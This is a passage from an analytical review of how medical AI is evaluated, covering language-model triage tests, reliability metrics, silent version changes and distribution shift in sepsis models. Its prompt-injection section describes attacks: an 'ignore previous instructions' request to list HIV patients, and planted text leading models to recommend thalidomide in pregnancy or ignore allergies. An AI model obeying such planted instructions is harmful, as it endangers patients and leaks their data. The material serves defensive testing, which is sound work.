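The result also depends on how the model has to answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same 60 vignettes on six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked a language model to rewrite each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts. A physician who had not seen any of the replies compared each rewrite with the original and rejected eight of the 60 (13%) because they changed the case as well as the wording, for example by weakening a sign of urgency.

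| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable triage, all vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but under-triage of emergencies tripled between the first row and the third. The judges assigned the second-highest level, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", to every free-text reply counted as under-triage. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions. Counting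 this reply as a missed emergency seems harsh, though a frightened patient might overlook the condition.

Two language models judged the free-text replies to the rewritten cases and disagreed on 11.5% of them. A physician labelled 24 replies, chosen to include many hard ones, and reviewed 15 contested labels. The physician's reading of what the model had literally recommended matched at least one judge in all 15, but the physician's own view of the right level fell within the official range in only six. Disagreement among doctors about the standard therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than misreading by the judges, although this conclusion rests on one physician, who was also a co-author.

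Fraile Navarro's team could not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they ran only one of the 16 conditions. Their results are a good reason not to quote 51.6% as a failure rate in real use, but they provide no evidence about the misleading remarks or the crisis banner.

The instructions given with a case also affect how models perform. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* compared 23 models and found that a more detailed prompt reduced the variance in accuracy between models 5.3-fold. A hospital should therefore treat its prompt as part of the policy it tests.

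### Changing the language

To test a change of language, the tester translates a case and has someone who speaks both languages confirm that the clinical facts are unchanged. Gabriel and Yusuf, whose X-ray audit appeared earlier, also wrote 20 cases in standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B and N-ATLAS, a Nigerian model built for local languages. Each model had to pick one of three diagnoses, so the answers could be scored without a judge.

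In Pidgin, Llama's accuracy fell from 80% to 65% and N-ATLAS's from 85% to 55%. With 20 cases, these are drops of three and six correct answers, so the first could easily be chance. In Yoruba-inflected English, N-ATLAS got only two fewer cases right than in standard English, but its diagnosis changed in eight of the 20. Accuracy understates how often the diagnosis changed because some changes corrected mistakes made in standard English or replaced one wrong answer with another.

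Both models are small and far less capable than the best available, and newer models may do much better. Because the test was entirely in one language, it can't show how much the language matters.

### Repeated runs and longer conversations

In a repeated-run test, the tester sends exactly the same message several times, each in a new conversation. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran 50 vignettes in Chinese three times on each of six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, in August 2026. Two urologists classified all 900 replies, with a kappa of 0.99.

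Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the same level of care in all three replies for 78% of vignettes, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96% for Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant. Claude missed the emergency in 5 of its 75 replies to emergency vignettes (6.7%). These misses involved 3 of the 25 emergency vignettes, so 12% received unsafe advice at least once. A single run might have exposed only one or two of these three vignettes. Four models missed no emergencies, but with only 25 different emergency vignettes, their failure rates could still be as high as 11% by the earlier formula.

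The urologists judged 3.1% of all replies dangerous. Some vignettes contained reassuring or misleading wording, but the study reports no matched comparison without it, so the effect of that wording is unknown.

Other recent models also under-triaged some high-risk cases in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested them on respiratory questions. The rate was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

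Reducing the randomness in a model's answers does not necessarily make them safer. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested a commercial model on Japanese symptom descriptions with almost all randomness removed. The answers became more reproducible, but the model still under-triaged patients with warning signs.

Most of these tests stop after one reply, although real consultations continue. Of the free-text replies that Fraile Navarro's team collected, 60% made the advice depend on information the patient had not given, and 37% included a question. The team proposes scripting the patient's answers so that every model can get the same information through its questions. Testers could then score the final advice and check whether the model still took into account an allergy mentioned ten messages earlier.

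### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to separate these results. It divides the reliability of agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools, into four properties.

*Consistency* is whether repeated runs give the same result. Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. Suppose one triage agent is always right about 80% of patients and always wrong about the rest, while another has an 80% chance of being right about each patient. Both have 80% accuracy, but the first has an outcome consistency of 1 and the second (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A hospital could learn which patients the first agent gets wrong and send them elsewhere, but it couldn't do that with the second.

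*Robustness* is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The changes include paraphrased instructions, tool failures and renamed data fields. Like accuracy in the Yoruba test, this ratio can miss changed answers, since it stays at 1 if a paraphrase corrects as many answers as it makes wrong. Medical testers should also count how many answers change.

*Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success. When its stated confidence is 80%, it should be right about 80% of the time. Its confidence should also be higher when it is right than when it is wrong, which testers can measure with AUROC. A predictable agent could pass its low-confidence cases to a nurse.

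*Safety* here means 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of the violations. An agent that makes a maximally severe error in 1% of tasks would still score 0.99, so Rabanser's team reports safety separately from its overall score.

They tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistant tasks and airline customer service. Overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. This may be partly because most models already scored near the maximum for handling tool failures and changed data formats. However, consistency stayed low, and many models remained sensitive to paraphrasing. None of the tasks was medical, and the team deliberately excluded attacks.

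### Instructions hidden in messages, records and images

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone supplies text that the model treats as an instruction. In a direct attack, the text is in the user's message. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user who tells a hospital's model to ignore its previous instructions and list all patients with HIV. In an indirect attack, the text is in something else the model reads, such as a clinical note or web page. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* points out that attackers can also hide instructions in images, file metadata or invisible characters.

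To test for prompt injection, the tester runs the model on the same patient case and question with and without planted text, and counts how often it gives the answer the attacker wanted. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) did this by running each of 12 scenarios three times on three lightweight models. The hidden text promoted a harmful or unsuitable treatment, sometimes using invented guidelines or research. The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations. Without an attack, the models gave unsafe advice in 4 of 108.

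Two exchanges later, the bad advice persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations. Claude 3 Haiku was the most resistant of the three models, and it refused to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended it every time. The treatments promoted by the attacks varied widely in how harmful they were, and 45 of the 108 attacks promoted red ginseng.

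The team then tried the thalidomide attack on stronger models, in five runs each. It succeeded in all five runs against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in four against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as about 55%, which would still be alarming. The threat is less convincing, because the attack assumes malicious code in the patient's browser that can rewrite messages before the model receives them. Code with that much access could probably rewrite the model's reply directly.

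*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested medical agents built on models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Direct attacks were generally more effective than indirect ones. The models reliably refused explicit requests for personal information but readily accepted instructions to disregard a patient's allergy, apparently because these looked like ordinary clinical judgement.

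Outside medicine, *INFUSE* (2026) found that newer or more capable models were not consistently more robust. Indirect attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with GPT-5.4 and 8.4% with the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. A hospital therefore can't assume that an upgrade will make its system harder to attack.

### Checking the judge and the test software

A medical test should also distinguish harmless compliance from dangerous compliance. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) rates the severity of each reply from 0 to 4 and reports the shares rated at least 2 and at least 3. It tests 13 open models, all now old. Indirect attacks produced a larger share of failures in the moderate band than direct attacks did. The indirect tests always give the model a poisoned document, so they measure the chance of harm once the system has retrieved one. The chance that it retrieves one in practice could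 be very small.

Lee, Jang and Choi compared three candidate judges with expert labels on 150 cases and chose Qwen 2.5 72B. The scoring software could read all of its outputs in that comparison, but only 72.8% of its judgements in the main experiment. They counted the rest as unsafe, which they describe as the conservative choice, so more than a quarter of the judgements counted as harm regardless of what the tested model had said. They also report results without the unreadable judgements, and those results are the better guide to how often an attack works. A separate check with two clinicians gave a kappa of 0.62, which is acceptable for comparing models but too low to trust on a single reply.

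Faulty test software can cause even larger errors. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) examined a general test of agents in which the scorer counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the targeted tool, regardless of how it used it. In a hospital, an agent that ordered the correct drug would fail such a test just for using the ordering system. Scoring the same recordings properly lowered the attack success rate from 21.7% to 1.2%. Another fault removed 91% of the planted texts before the agent could read them, but the test still counted each as an attack. After the corrections, the attack success rate for one model fell from 62.8% to zero, even though the model had read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks.

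These faults can make a system look better or worse than it is, so testers should confirm that the planted text reached the model and check exactly what the agent did. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) recommends protecting agents in use by placing safety controls in the software that coordinates their work, since models cannot be relied on to recognise planted text. For example, an ordering system could reject any drug on the patient's allergy list, whatever reason the agent gives for prescribing it.

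### Agents as auditors of clinical models

Language models can also run robustness tests on other systems. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave three language model agents a clinical prediction model, patient data and written instructions for an audit. The agents had to write and run the code themselves, using at most 40 commands. Each agent audited six prediction models three times each. Three of the models diagnosed breast cancer, and the other three predicted death in intensive care.

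Eniolade did not ask the agents to discover unknown flaws. The instructions specified four measurements in detail:

- how much accuracy falls under an attack based on the fast gradient sign method
- whether an attacker can tell that a patient's record was in the training data
- how well predicted risks match observed outcomes
- how far a patient's data must move before the prediction changes

The agents then combined these into a score out of 100. To pass, the score had to be within 5 points of a reference answer and each component within 0.10.

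Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each passed all 18 audits, and GPT-4o passed 11. In its seven failures, GPT-4o produced no report five times, produced an empty file once, and added up correct components wrongly once. The 18 audits cost about $12 with Claude and $8 with GPT-4.1. These results are very good evidence that agents can carry out a well-specified audit cheaply. Stronger models were already available at the time.

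It is much weaker evidence that the audits would protect patients. The attack uses a simpler stand-in model to estimate harmful directions. Two of the audited models got a perfect score for resisting it, but Eniolade acknowledges that the stand-in may have failed to find directions that would harm them. A model with no resistance to the attack could also avoid a "not recommended" verdict. Resistance counts for 35% of the overall score, so perfect marks elsewhere would give the model 65, just enough for "conditional".

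Two of the three agents got everything right, so the task is also too easy for comparing newer ones. A harder test would plant known flaws in clinical models, give the agents no instructions on how to find them, and count the flaws they find and their false alarms.

### Silent changes of model version

Each of these results applies to a particular version of a model, and a supplier can change the version, its default settings or its hidden instructions without telling the hospital. Monitoring the inputs would not detect such a change to the policy, because the patients and their questions stay the same.

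Researchers try to limit this problem in various ways. Eniolade names dated versions of the two OpenAI models, which makes the audits easier to repeat. *Four general‐purpose large language models*, a comparison on knee replacement questions, collected all its answers on one day. Ramaswamy's team tested ChatGPT Health over three days and warned that its behaviour might change with updates. Fraile Navarro's team collected 77 of the 2,520 replies in its replication five months after the rest, so even one dataset can mix versions. None of these studies measured a silent change directly by testing the same service before and after it.

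A hospital can do this by keeping a fixed set of cases and rerunning them on a schedule and after every announced update. It should compare the results case by case. Suppose the old version is right on 450 of 500 cases. The new one gets 30 of those wrong and corrects 12 earlier mistakes, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86.4%. If the two percentages came from separate samples, the difference would not be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.08). McNemar's test uses only the cases that changed:

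χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 7.7

Here b is the number of cases that got worse and c is the number that got better. The result gives p ≈ 0.006, which is good evidence of a real decline. Random variation between runs does not bias the test, because without a real change about as many answers should get worse as get better.

The cases should be private. Ramaswamy's vignettes are public, so a later model's training data could include them and inflate its score. The hospital should also test its own complete system, with its usual prompt, documents and tools, because changing any of these can alter the advice even if the model stays the same.

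## Distribution shift: measured losses and worst-case estimates

A learned policy's decisions can get worse over the years even if the policy stays the same, because patients, instruments and doctors' habits change. A hospital that buys a policy built elsewhere faces such differences from the first day.

### Kinds of shift

In this table, X stands for the inputs a policy receives and Y for the outcome.

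| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Patient mix, P(X) | A hospital opens a transplant unit |
| Outcome frequency, P(Y) | Sepsis becomes half as common |
| Measurement | New monitors read 8 mmHg lower than the old ones |
| Clinical practice | Doctors start ordering a lactate test for every patient |
| Relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y given X) | Bacteria become resistant to the usual antibiotic |

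These kinds of shift overlap, because a change in measurement can also change the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome. If new monitors read 8 mmHg low, for example, a recorded pressure of 60 mmHg means a true pressure of 68, so it indicates a lower risk of death than the same reading did before.

Positive predictive value falls when the outcome becomes rarer, even if the model is unchanged, as in the earlier example of a sepsis alert. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, if 10% of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, an alert fires correctly for 80 and wrongly for 90, so its positive predictive value is 47%. If 5% do, it fires correctly for 40 and wrongly for 95, and its positive predictive value drops to 30%.

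The right response depends on why sepsis became rarer. If patients with sepsis have the same signs as before, and so do patients without it, the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but its predicted risks are too high because the same signs now indicate a lower risk. When prevalence falls from 10% to 5%, multiplying the predicted odds by (5/95)/(10/90) = 0.47 corrects this, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 32%. If sepsis became rarer only because the patients are younger, and the model already takes age into account, the change is a covariate shift. Each patient's predicted risk is then still right, and the same correction would make it wrong.

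Laboratories cause many shifts in measurement. When a hospital replaces its troponin assay (a blood test for heart damage), the new one may report results per litre instead of per millilitre, which multiplies every number by 1,000. In pathology, the shade of a stained tissue slide depends on the batch of dye, the timing and the scanner. If one hospital stains its slides darker and also treats more cancer, a network trained on slides from several hospitals could learn to associate dark slides with cancer. It would then raise false alarms at other laboratories that stain darkly.

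Microbial resistance changes which treatment is right. *Artificial Intelligence and Bioengineering Approaches for Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction* (Frandeș, Azamfirei and colleagues, 2026) notes that resistance patterns differ between hospitals and regions, and that a conventional antibiogram (a hospital's summary of which antibiotics work against which bacteria) does not show how resistance is changing. A policy trained on old results could keep recommending a drug that no longer works. It could also speed up the change in resistance, because heavy use of broad-spectrum antibiotics favours resistant bacteria. Most studies in this field are retrospective and come from a single centre, so there is little evidence of how quickly such policies decay.

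### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented performance losses are in the sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) summarises a validation of the model at one large academic centre. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

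One likely reason is that version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects infection already, so a model that relies on those orders depends on local habits and often gives its warning too late. Version 2, released in 2022, replaces the regression formula with a large set of decision trees, and each health system can tune it on its own records. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, though more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

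Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it. At each site, they set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
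| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median stay, all patients | 0.9 days | 1.25 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 clearly outperforms version 1, which had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% at the same four sites. This comparison is much fairer than comparing version 2 with the AUROC of 0.63, which came from a separate study. Some of the improvement may come from local tuning, since version 1 used the same fixed formula everywhere.

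Even so, staff would get roughly three to seven false alarms for every correct one. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, MetroHealth's positive predictive value would have been about 50% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

A hospital that copies another's threshold may catch fewer cases than it expects. A threshold of 14 was needed to catch 60% of cases in Michigan, so Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer there, probably far fewer. Some of the difference between the thresholds may come from the tuning, which gave each site its own version of the model.

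The results also exclude patients who developed sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the scores, because Epic advises against using scores that early, but a hospital wants to know how many of its patients the model will catch. In Michigan, counting the excluded patients as missed would lower sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

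Differences in AUROC between hospitals are hard to interpret because AUROC depends partly on the mix of patients. Dutta's team trained version 2 on local records from the Mass General Brigham system, then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters there. AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Few of those patients had sepsis, and many were probably easy to distinguish from patients who did, which would raise the overall AUROC. In Wong's study, the two sites with the highest AUROC also had the shortest stays, so their patients may have been easier to rank.

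The definition of sepsis affects measured performance about as much as the hospital does. For the same model and patients, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.94 under a definition based on a national quality measure, 0.89 under the usual research definition, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A hospital that changes its definition could therefore see an apparent loss or gain in performance. The team detected no drift, but the study lasted less than six months.

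### Moving a model between intensive-care units

The Epic studies don't show how much performance a model loses when a hospital uses it unchanged, because each site tuned or trained its own version. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, using 216,536 intensive-care stays from three databases: MIMIC-IV (one hospital in Boston), eICU (many American hospitals) and HiRID (one Swiss hospital). They trained three types of neural network on one database and tested them on another.

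The networks had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.69 when imported unchanged, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 for networks trained on all the local data. The imported networks' AUROC was 0.06 to 0.13 lower, depending on the network and the pair of databases, which is a large loss given that even the local networks were mediocre.

The inputs differed between every pair of databases. Of 48 measurements that vary during a stay, 7 showed a medium or large difference between the two American databases, compared with 16 and 18 between each of those and the Swiss one. Some of these differences may not come from the patients themselves. Values for band neutrophils, a type of immature white blood cell, ran from 0% to 100% in one database and from 0% to 10% in the others, perhaps because the laboratories report them differently. If so, converting the units would be a better fix than retraining.

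The team compared five ways to deploy a model in a new unit:

- use the imported model unchanged
- fine-tune or retrain it on local data
- train a new model on local data only
- train on both datasets with a method that makes their internal representations similar (domain adaptation)
- pool the two datasets and train one model

The best method depended on the amount of local data. Retraining did best with up to 8,000 local stays, and domain adaptation did best between 8,000 and 32,000. Above that, pooling gave the highest AUROC on average, and local training did best on a measure that gives more weight to correct alerts. Fine-tuning, which usually adjusts a model less than retraining does, was consistently weak, although it was the standard method in earlier research.

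A hospital with little data still gains from an imported model. One type of network trained on only 5% of the Swiss data had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.68 or 0.69 for the imported American versions. With half of the data, the local network matched them. These figures come from large, well-documented databases, and a small hospital with poorer records could need more data to match an imported model.

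### Changes over time

Shifts within one hospital can be just as abrupt. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used 239,246 admissions to the Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. They trained a model on each year's admissions to predict death in hospital and tested each model on all 12 years. The models generally did best when the training and test years were both before, or both after, the hospital's switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, two versions of the codes for diagnoses and procedures.

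The switch raised the number of codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. The team grouped both versions into the same broad chapters, but some common groups of procedures still became rarer in the records and others more common. The share of patients who died stayed stable, so much of the apparent change in patients was probably a change in how staff described them. The switch would not have affected a policy that uses only vital signs.

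The evidence that the new codes caused the loss is suggestive at best. The team showed that the data and the models' performance each split into an early and a late period at roughly the same time, but two steady trends unrelated to coding could produce the same pattern. The admission years were also approximate, because the database disguises dates to protect patients. The statistical tests measured whether the splits matched, not how much accuracy the models lost.

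Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, give a clearer picture of cause and effect because they made most of the changes to the data themselves. Their model predicts from glucose sensor readings whether a person with type 1 diabetes will have low glucose in the next hour. On unaltered data, it had an AUROC of 0.946 and a sensitivity of 90%. They then altered the readings, or tested the model on selected patients, and measured how far the inputs had moved from the training data using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones.

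| Change | Distance from training data | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high | 0.020 | AUROC steady, sensitivity much lower |
| Patients with highly variable glucose | 0.042 | AUROC steady, sensitivity higher |
| Sensor in use only 10–20% of the past week | 0.053 | Little change |
| 5% random noise in each reading | 0.144 | AUROC lower, many more false alarms |

The size of a shift in the inputs is a poor guide to the harm it does. The smallest change in the table, a sensor that reads 20 mg/dL too high, is the most dangerous. It makes every patient look safer, so fewer reach the alert threshold and the model misses more episodes of low glucose. Patients with highly variable glucose were twice as far from the training data, but the model caught more of their episodes.

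Random noise caused the opposite error by creating sudden false drops between readings, which led the model to predict low glucose. Leung's team used an older type of sensor and studied one change at a time, and real sensors could fail in more complicated ways.

### Estimating the loss in advance

Testing at more hospitals is the best way to find such losses, but a tester often has data from only one. That hospital's data still contains groups of patients who may be more common elsewhere. The tester can look for the group on which the model does worst and estimate how it would perform if every patient came from that group. This is the same worst-case approach as using ambiguity sets in simulators, but applied to real records.

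Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness to Dataset Shift*, turn this into a calculation. Let μ be the expected error for patients with given characteristics, and s the smallest share of the data that the group may contain. The worst-case average error is

R(s) = max over h of E[h · μ] / s, subject to 0 ≤ h ≤ 1 and E[h] = s

Here h is the fraction of each type of patient that the group includes. The solution is the average expected error over the share s of patients whose expected error is highest. A smaller s allows a larger shift.

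The tester must rank patients by expected error, not by the errors the model actually made. If a model is wrong about 10% of patients, the worst tenth by actual error will always have an error rate of 100%.

This version allows any change in the mix of patients, which may be far more than the tester intends. To study a change in test ordering alone, the tester can hold other variables, Z, fixed. The condition E[h] = s then becomes E[h | Z] = s for every value of Z, so the group must contain the same share, s, of the patients at each value.

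For example, suppose a sepsis model has these error rates, and each of the four groups contains 250 patients:

| | No lactate test | Lactate test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 2% | 6% |
| 65 and over | 26% | 30% |

The average error is 16%. If the worst case can be any half of the patients, it is everyone aged 65 and over, whose average error is 28%. If the age mix must stay the same, the worst half is the tested patients in both age groups, whose average error is 18%. The 28% figure applies to a hospital with no younger patients and the 18% figure to one that tests everybody, so an evaluator worried about testing habits needs the 18% figure.

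Real data have too many variables for a table like this, so Subbaswamy's team estimates the worst case in steps:

1. Split the test data into several parts.
2. For each part, use the other parts to fit a model that predicts the error from the patient's characteristics.
3. Find the cut-off that selects the worst share s at each value of Z.
4. Average the predicted errors of the selected patients, and use their actual errors to correct for mistakes in the prediction.

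The team applied this to two sepsis models trained on emergency records from one hospital, where 11% of patients received a certain laboratory test. Doctors tend to order tests for patients they are worried about, so a model can learn to treat the order itself as a sign of illness. The order is a weaker sign of illness in a hospital that tests more freely. One of the two models was trained to be less sensitive to such differences.

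A share s is hard to interpret medically, so the team converted it into a testing rate. If 11% of patients get the test, a group containing 47% of all patients can have a testing rate of at most about 11/47, or 23%. Experts thought no hospital would test more than half of its patients, which corresponds to a share of 21%. The specially trained model stayed above the team's safety limit for shares down to 21%. The ordinary model fell below the limit once the share dropped under 35%, equivalent to a testing rate of about 31%.

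The team then tested the ordinary model at a second hospital, which had a similar age mix and a testing rate of 23%. The model's accuracy there almost exactly matched the worst-case estimate for that rate. This result is encouraging, but it is only one comparison. Sepsis was also more common at the second hospital (2.8% against 2.1%), which could account for part of the drop.

The safety limit was a poor choice because it was the accuracy of a model that never predicts sepsis, which is 97.9% when 2.1% of patients have it. The alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would fail this test with an accuracy of only 90%, even though it catches most patients with sepsis. The method also works with other measures of error, and one that counted a missed case as worse than a false alarm would be more useful.

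Changing the measure can't make up for patients missing from the data. Reweighting can increase a rare group's share of the test data, but if all the test patients were in the emergency department, it can't be used to predict how the model will perform in intensive care. Estimates for very small groups are also imprecise because they are based on few patients.

### Why guarding against every shift is too pessimistic

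A worst-case estimate that allows every variable to change can be too pessimistic to be useful for comparing models. When Subbaswamy's team calculated one for two sepsis models, both failed under even minor shifts and had nearly identical worst-case accuracy, although only one of them copes with different testing habits. A regulator who relied on this estimate would have rejected both.

Estimates of a policy's value have the same problem. In *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2022) asked experts which variables could plausibly change and let only those vary. They tested this on a sepsis simulator with a reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death, where hospitals might differ in their share of patients with diabetes and in how much those patients' glucose varies.

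| Variables allowed to change | Estimated policy value |
|---|---|
| None | −0.037 |
| Only how glucose changes | −0.662 |
| All | −0.939 |

If we ignore discounting, these values correspond to about 48, 17 and 3 survivors in a hundred. An estimate of 3 survivors is useless for choosing a policy, because almost any policy would look hopeless under the same assumptions. The expert-limited estimate is less extreme but probably still too low, because it assumes that glucose changes in the most harmful way at every step, which rarely happens in real patients.

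A second experiment used the records of 5,528 patients on the blood thinner warfarin, which include each patient's correct dose. Singh and colleagues changed the racial mix of the test patients and tried to estimate how often a policy would still choose correctly. The expert-guided method, which allowed only race to shift, gave the best estimate. Allowing everything to shift did worse than ignoring the shift, with a mean squared error of about 0.7 (equivalent to being off by about 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1) compared with about 0.1. The test favored the expert-guided method, though, because the "expert" knew exactly which variable the researchers had changed.

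Real experts will sometimes name the wrong variables, and they find it even harder to say how large a change to allow. In a further test on artificial data, the expert-guided method did best for moderate shifts. Ignoring shifts was fine when they were small, and allowing every variable to change did better than the expert-guided method when they were very large. Converting the limit on change into a testing rate, as in the sepsis study, is a good way to help experts set it, since a doctor can judge whether half of all patients might get a blood test but can't judge an abstract limit on a distribution.

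Some shifts don't need a worst case at all. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, point out that a new site's patient mix is usually observable in advance, so testers can correct for it directly. They can then reserve the worst case for the relation between inputs and outcome, which nobody can observe until outcomes arrive. For a policy π, this gives the value

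V(π) = average over X of [ min over Q of E_Q(Y | X, π(X)) ], where KL(Q‖P) ≤ δ at each X

P is the outcome distribution in the old data, and Q is a possible new one. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and δ is the largest divergence allowed.

Suppose survival under a policy was 95% in one group of patients and 80% in another, and 70% of the new hospital's patients are in the first group. Correcting for the mix gives an expected survival of 90.5%. With the limit δ set at 0.028, survival could fall to about 89% in the first group and 70% in the second, for a worst case of about 83% overall. Most doctors would have no opinion on whether 0.028 is the right limit, but they could discuss whether survival in the second group might fall by ten percentage points.

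Wang and colleagues also assume that there is no hidden confounding and that every type of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. Other estimates from past records share these assumptions, which often fail in hospitals, and their worst-case estimate does not cover the resulting error.

### When accuracy and decision quality come apart

A fall in accuracy matters only if it changes what happens to patients. Suppose an alert fires when predicted risk exceeds 20%, and a shift makes the model confuse patients at 1% risk with patients at 4%. If most patients are in this range, AUROC could drop noticeably, but staff would receive the same alerts because none of these patients comes near the threshold.

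The opposite is more dangerous, because decisions can get worse while accuracy appears stable. Net benefit is a measure that can reveal this. It subtracts the cost of false alarms from the benefit of correct ones:

net benefit = (correct alerts − w × false alerts) / number of patients

The weight w is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a correct alert. If staff would accept at most two false alarms to catch one patient with sepsis, w is 0.5. The alert from the start of this section has a net benefit of (80 − 45)/1,000 = 0.035 when 10% of patients develop sepsis. When 5% do, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same, but the net benefit falls to (40 − 47.5)/1,000 = −0.0075, so the hospital would do better to switch the alert off.

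Tranchellini and colleagues could not calculate such measures because the three databases do not record the necessary costs and working practices. Their results therefore do not show whether a unit with an imported model should stop using it or only change its threshold.

An accurate model can also warn too late to be useful. In the four-system Epic study, the model ranked patients better at Emory than in Michigan, but its typical correct warning came 1.9 hours before sepsis at Emory and 7.3 hours before in Michigan. An alert has little value if doctors have already acted. When Dutta's team counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues made a similar adjustment by a different method, and AUROC fell by at most 0.03. Because these results differ so much, a hospital should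 run this check on its own data.

An early, accurate prediction can become less useful if the treatment works less often. Suppose a sepsis alert leads doctors to give an antibiotic early, and 85% of patients survive if the drug works against their infection, compared with 70% if it doesn't. If the drug works in 90% of cases, 83.5% of these patients survive. If resistance spreads until it works in only 60%, survival falls to 79%. The model may still identify patients with sepsis as accurately as before, so a hospital that tracks only the model's accuracy would not notice the extra deaths.

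## Detecting decay before outcomes are known

A hospital can't track a model's accuracy until it knows what happened to the patients. Checking a prediction that a patient will die within two weeks can take the full two weeks. A cancer relapse may take years to appear, and a hospital may never learn that a patient died at home after discharge.

Rare outcomes also accumulate slowly. Suppose a mortality alert used to catch 60% of the patients who went on to die and now catches 50%. A hospital needs data on about 150 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the 5% significance level. A ward that admits 50 patients a week, of whom 4% die, would take about 75 weeks to record that many. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) used simulated mental-health data to test the effect of delayed outcomes. When outcomes arrived a month late, a detector that relied on them raised no alarm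 during the 20-step simulation.

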